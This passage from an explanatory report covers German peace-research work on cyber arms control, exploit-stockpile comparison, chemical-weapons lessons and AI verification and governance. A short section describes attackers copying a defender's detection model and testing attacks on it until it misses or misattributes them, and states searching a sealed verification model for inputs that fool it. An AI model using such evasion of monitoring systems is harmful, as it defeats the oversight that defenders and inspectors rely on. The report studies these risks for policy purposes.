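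Suppose that state A and state B each hold four flaws, which are numbered here for simplicity.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile before the comparison | 2, 5, 7, 11 | 3, 5, 11, 14 |
| Matches that the state learns of | 5, 11 | 5, 11 |
| Stockpile after both flaws are repaired | 2, 7 | 3, 14 |

Neither state finds out which other flaws its rival holds. But the result depends on which flaws they enter. If A leaves out flaw 11, the only match is flaw 5, and B may wrongly believe that only it knows about flaw 11. So although a match is good evidence that both states know a flaw, they can't tell from the lack of one what the other holds. A could also enter all its flaws, learn of both matches, quietly protect its own government's computers and never tell the manufacturer. B could report the flaws itself, but the calculation cannot force either state to do so.

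If the identifiers are too detailed, two states may describe the same flaw differently and miss the match, but if they are too general, different flaws may look the same. Reinhold reports that the design balances these risks and prevents false matches. It also withstands attempts to discover a rival's flaws by trying huge numbers of identifiers.

This is the only one of the three proposals that the researchers have built and tested. Philipp Kühn first made a prototype based on a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot secretly change. The cryptographers Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider then developed the version with multi-party computation. It does not give results in real time, but Reinhold considers it fast enough for arms control. States could join or leave at any time, and no neutral authority would have to run it. The tests give little evidence of whether a government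 would enter its real secrets.

It is also unclear how much the system would remove. In the RAND study, other people had found and published only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile of secret flaws after a year. This suggests that the overlap between two states' stockpiles could be small, though the figure does not measure that overlap, which outsiders do not know. The study dates from 2017, before AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers.

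### Lessons from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an obvious model, because it bans weapons that states can make from ordinary industrial materials. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Its members finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023, monitored by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Reinhold and Reuter note that the members had to extend an earlier deadline of 2012.

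In *Difficult but Possible* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2026), Krichbaum, Pleil and Reuter ask what cyber arms control could learn from this success. According to PEASEC's summary, they answer that states could adopt a broad definition of cyber weapons and regulate the contexts in which people use the technology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in an amount that suits that purpose. The ban therefore covers new poisons automatically but lets a dye factory keep working. A similar rule for software would cover tools that nobody has invented yet and still allow security testing.

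An inspector who finds tonnes of a dangerous chemical in a small laboratory has good reason to suspect a weapons programme. Quantity doesn't help inspectors judge the purpose of an exploit, because a single copy is enough for either an attack or a legitimate test. They also can't confirm that an exploit has been destroyed, because a state that deletes one copy in front of them may have others. Inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant, but the nearest equivalent for computers is monitoring network traffic, which leaves gaps.

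Krichbaum and her co-authors also recommend giving more attention to an attribution mechanism as part of soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent in 2018, when they gave the OPCW the power to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. A similar body for cyberattacks could make more credible accusations than a single government can. It would still depend on evidence that intelligence services prefer not to share, and digital traces are easier to fake than traces of nerve gas.

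"What Cyber Weapons Regulation can learn from Chemical Weapons Arms Control", a chapter by the same three authors in the *CNTR Monitor 2026*, brings the comparison into the cluster's advice to policymakers. For cyber weapons, only verification without a treaty is possible at present.

The model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is itself under strain. In CISSM's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the American arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg accuses Russia of openly disregarding the treaty and trying to undermine the OPCW. Even a treaty with a clear definition, inspectors and nearly universal membership cannot make a powerful state comply.

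### The case against cyber arms control

Some specialists doubt that this approach makes sense. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber Disarmament*, argues that states cannot count or dismantle cyber capabilities as separate objects, because these capabilities consist of software, expertise and ways of organising work, much of which also serves civilian purposes. Even if inspectors could find every hidden program and confirm that a state had deleted all its exploits, the state could still employ people to write new ones.

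The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* adds that states cannot measure their relative strength in cyberspace or be sure what military effect the technology will have. Without that knowledge, they can hardly negotiate a balance. The piece also lists monitoring and enforcement as obstacles.

The Darmstadt group replies, in part, that arms control does not have to mean disarmament. Reinhold and Reuter describe it as a gradual process that often starts with modest commitments. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, for example, prohibited all tests except those underground but did not limit arsenals. An agreement to spare hospitals from cyberattacks or to keep unalterable records would be a similar first step, and neither would require states to measure their relative strength.

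They also argue that people made cyberspace, unlike the sea where submarines hide, so engineers could build future networks that are easier to monitor. This would need the consent of the companies and technical committees that set the standards, so it faces one of the obstacles from the interview study. It could also weaken privacy for everyone else on those networks.

The two sides are closer on vulnerabilities than they seem. Benincasa wants Europe to strengthen how it handles and discloses them, and ExTRUST serves the same aim. Once a manufacturer repairs a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, whether or not anyone can define a cyber weapon. The group has a weaker answer on enforcement, because its technical proposals could help expose some violations but do not settle how other states should respond.

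## What does this research imply for the governance of AI?

An AI model is software, so a treaty on AI would face many of the same obstacles as one on cyber weapons. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Some of the Darmstadt proposals may therefore work better for AI than for the cyber weapons that Reinhold and Reuter addressed. PEASEC and its CNTR partners have also studied how states compete over AI, how it affects weapons and how it could help inspectors.

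### Arms race or innovation race?

In a 2025 article in the journal *Geopolitics*, Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Reuter argued that the competition over AI is a "geopolitical innovation race", not the arms race that governments often describe. They mean a contest for technological supremacy between networks of companies, states and research institutes that also cooperate. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise the study and their chapter in the 2025 Monitor in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, written for FIfF, a German association of computer scientists.

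The study compares 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU on four features that would look different in an arms race.

| Feature | In an arms race | In the strategy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | One side wins what the other loses | Rivalry, but also shared gains, for instance from common standards |
| Participants | States acting as single units | States steering networks of companies, ministries and universities |
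| Motives | Security | Security mixed with economic growth and status |
| Meaning of AI | A weapon | Mostly a general technology that serves national interests |

The US papers stress leadership and free markets, the Chinese papers stress direction by the state, and the European papers stress regulation and liability. AI weapons, such as the "killer bees" in one Chinese document, appear only occasionally. According to PEASEC's summary, *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, opportunities for cross-border cooperation exist but are rarely used.

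Schmid and colleagues recommend that politicians avoid the arms race metaphor, discuss problems openly but without nationalist language, and strengthen international standards and regulation. They fear that the metaphor helps to cause an arms race. A government that believes it is in one may put speed before safety and see little point in negotiating limits on autonomous weapons.

A study of strategy papers cannot test that fear, because it shows what governments write, not how their words affect their decisions. The government papers that the German article cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the AI boom that followed. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the US government and American industry have moved closer together since 2025.

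In 2025 the member states of the United Nations agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, according to SIPRI. Governments can evidently still cooperate, although such a panel does not restrict anyone's technology.

Such cooperation alone does not show that "arms race" is the wrong term, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties and inspected each other's missile factories during theirs. Export controls, such as the American restrictions on chip-making technology for China, are better evidence for the arms-race view. They cost a country's own companies sales, so a government that imposes them is putting its advantage over rivals ahead of shared gains. PRIF's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes export controls as the only field of arms control that still interests states internationally.

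Other observers also see competition over AI as more than economic. The US government called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", a framing that the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. ISPSW (2026), a German security consultancy, argues that this race differs from ordinary innovation races because control of AI now decides international influence, as control of energy and raw materials once did. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes a boom in the market for military and dual-use AI since 2025 and warns that countries may build incompatible national technologies in pursuit of security.

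Some of the cluster's members sound less hopeful than Schmid and Reuter. Göttsche, Daase, Reinhold and Schörnig helped write *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter in the Friedensgutachten, the yearly report of the German peace research institutes. They describe AI more as an amplifier of rivalry between powers than as a neutral advance. They also want Europe to depend less on both the US and China, which is a sensible precaution but could weaken the ties that make cooperation worthwhile.

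The term "arms race" fits military AI and the struggle over advanced chips better than it fits the rest of the AI economy, where companies sell to foreign customers and researchers build on one another's work.

### AI in weapons

In his chapter on military AI in the first Monitor, *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the Military* (2024), Reinhold found that armed forces in Ukraine and Gaza mainly used AI to speed up planning. Ukrainian systems predicted troop movements, while the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel marked people and objects as possible targets. A person may still make the final decision when using such systems, but the software has already selected which data to treat as relevant, in many small steps that the operator cannot see.

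Explainable AI, a set of methods for showing how a system reached its result, might make these choices visible. Reinhold points out that these methods usually make a system slower and less capable, so he doubts that they will spread unless the law requires them. Arms control tries to slow down decisions in a crisis so that governments have time to talk, but PRIF notes that military AI speeds them up.

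Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, expect the same pressure in cyberspace, where an attack may require a response within moments. Developers can easily add AI to cyber weapons, because both are software and they can train the system in an exact simulation of its environment. Defenders then have a reason to let their software respond without human approval. If it strikes back by mistake, their government may be unable to explain to the other side what happened. Real-time explanations would not help much, since a person needs time to read them.

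AI could also make attribution less reliable. An attacker who stole a defender's model and training data could build a copy and test attacks on it until it failed to detect them or attributed them to somebody else. But AI can also recognise an attacker's habits in code that has changed since the last attack. Reinhold and Reuter suggest using this ability to track the spread of cyber weapons, because a search for an exact piece of code will miss modified versions.

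AI itself looks as hard to restrict as other software, and often only the declared purpose separates a military system from a civilian one. Reinhold and Reuter ask whether states could regulate trade in training data instead. Since data are as easy to copy as programs, this would probably run into the same problem. The Friedensgutachten similarly concludes that controlling AI in general would require governments to control abstract functions instead of products, which is hardly practicable.

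### What AI-found flaws mean for exploit stockpiles

AI can generate new malware from databases of known vulnerabilities, as Reinhold noted in the 2024 CNTR Monitor. AI models can also search software for unreported flaws.

PEASEC published its proposals on secret stockpiles of software flaws before AI tools for finding such flaws were common, so the implications of AI described here are inferences, not the group's findings. ExTRUST, the system for comparing two states' stockpiles without revealing them, is useful only if both hold some of the same flaws. Older research suggested that the overlap might be small. If rival states now search the same software with similar AI models, they will probably find more of the same flaws, so ExTRUST would produce more matches. States would also have less reason to hoard a flaw that somebody else is likely to find soon.

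But a match helps only if the manufacturer repairs the flaw. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers can repair them, two states that report a shared flaw will only add it to a long queue, and both could keep using it in the meantime. Money and staff for repairs might then do more for security than a better way of comparing stockpiles.

Stockpiles may also matter less. A state with a capable model could search for a flaw when it needs one instead of storing hundreds in advance, so a limit on stored exploits would not restrain it much. Who has access to such models and how much computing power they can use would matter more. The Friedensgutachten chapter adds that AI lets people without deep expertise develop malicious software, so an agreement between a few states would cover a shrinking share of possible attackers.

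### AI as a tool for inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency now operates more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, according to the same chapter. Most of what they record is routine, and AI could pick out the images that deserve a closer look. In describing the 2025 Monitor, PEASEC says that AI could make verification more effective by evaluating large amounts of data. Peace missions and ceasefire monitors have already used early AI systems. PRIF reports that the 2026 Monitor also describes AI as a way to simplify selecting and evaluating data, provided that developers make it trustworthy.

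The software is hard to trust because a violation may go unnoticed if it overlooks the removal of nuclear material. Too many false alarms would waste inspectors' time and put innocent states under suspicion. Real violations are also rare, so developers have few examples for training and testing.

The Friedensgutachten expresses hope that explainable AI will create trust but says that it exists for only a few areas. With camera images, a lack of explanation is tolerable when the system raises an alarm, because an inspector can look at the picture. It matters more when the system raises no alarm, since nobody will look at the pictures it has discarded. Inspectors could also check a random sample of those.

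Explanations can even be a drawback, because a state that lets inspectors measure a nuclear warhead does not want them to learn how the warhead works. Reinhold and Reuter therefore see an advantage in AI's opacity. A closed system could process the secret measurements and show the inspectors only whether the object is a weapon. To prevent tampering, the parties would protect the program and its trained model with a digital seal, which works like the fingerprints in the proposed network records.

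The seal would show that nobody had altered the system since both sides approved it, but not that its answers were correct. The two states would have to test that together. But a state that has the model for testing can also search for objects that fool it, a trick Reinhold and Reuter fear cyber attackers might use. The states would still need independent checks, and the sealed system could at best be one piece of evidence among several.

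According to PRIF, the 2026 Monitor recommends that Germany support new verification technologies in negotiations and fund the step from basic research to practical use. The Friedensgutachten proposes starting with an international workshop on AI in verification. This is a modest but good idea because states are more likely to accept a tool they helped to design. The chapter also warns that states that fall behind in AI will find it hard to catch up. They would have to trust software that their rivals understand better than they do.

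### From cyber verification to AI treaties

Reinhold's 2024 chapter ends with some hope for arms control, because powerful AI needs specialised servers and network equipment. One of Nvidia's newest AI units at the time drew about 1,500 watts, and data centres that combine tens or hundreds of thousands of them use 100 megawatts or more. The measurements he and Reuter proposed for military cyber facilities, such as power, cooling and network capacity, would easily reveal a site this large, but a small team of hackers would be harder to detect.

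Reinhold's example of a workable limit was a 2023 US executive order that set a threshold for regulation based on the computing power needed to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the CNTR Monitor chapter's main precedent no longer applies. Such a threshold would also go out of date, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

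Outside research supports the focus on hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) examines past nuclear agreements and argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than the tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. States would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need to set up an inspection system early, even if it was incomplete, so that they could close its gaps quickly once the political will existed. CNTR's physicists similarly argue for developing nuclear verification before treaty negotiations begin.

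AMC, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (AMC 2026). For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Chip factories would be an obvious place for a similar check on AI, because a few companies make most advanced chips, but inspectors would also have to follow the chips to their buyers, since one truck can carry thousands. The most important factories are also in Taiwan, which China claims as its own, so even deciding who may inspect them would be politically contentious.

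A count of chips shows how much computing a state can do but not what it computes, and the same chips can train a medical system or one that selects targets. To help with this, data centres could keep unalterable records of their training runs, as Reinhold and Reuter proposed for network connections in their cyber work. The records alone would not reveal a run that nobody logged, but inspectors could compare them with the number of chips and the electricity those chips used. A large secret run would then appear as a mismatch, unless the state had also hidden the data centre.

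None of this helps much once training is over. The finished model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and people can copy these as easily as an exploit. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian institute oiip, Späth (2026) observes that open models regularly catch up with the leading ones within months. A limit on hardware could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it. Developers also cannot recall a model once it is published. For models already in circulation, the lesson from cyber arms control is to agree on what states may do with them, as Pleil proposed for cyber weapons.

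It is also unclear who would carry out inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compares inspections under past treaties and recommends starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing international institutions for later. This suits an industry in which a few companies train the leading models, but each government would have to believe a rival's reports about the rival's own companies. According to SIPRI, many international discussions of AI and security in 2025 were still about terms and concerns rather than concrete measures.

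### What the group does not cover

The group's AI papers listed by PEASEC and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium deal with state rivalry, public trust, cyber weapons and the movement of AI between civilian and defence research. A 2025 paper examines what the arms industry says about human control of autonomous weapons. None of the listed papers is about alignment (making advanced models pursue the goals their developers intend) or how AI companies test and release their models. The innovation race study includes loss of human control only as one of the risks that government papers mention.

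CNTR chose a similar focus for the 2025 Monitor. In the press release (idw, 2025), Göttsche said that gloomy visions of fully automated war often dominate the debate, and that the cluster looks instead at technologies that are already in use or soon will be. This makes its advice more useful to a foreign ministry that has to make decisions now. But inspectors can only check a limit after somebody has decided what to limit, and for advanced AI that decision depends partly on research into which models are dangerous and why.

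PRIF notes that developers of leading models have had to add safeguards to stop people from using them to learn how to make chemical or biological weapons. The Friedensgutachten cites the dispute between the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic as a sign that objections from business have little effect against the interests of powerful states. A treaty on AI would have to address both the misuse of models and companies' limited influence over states, because private companies rather than armed forces develop most of the models that inspectors would want to examine.
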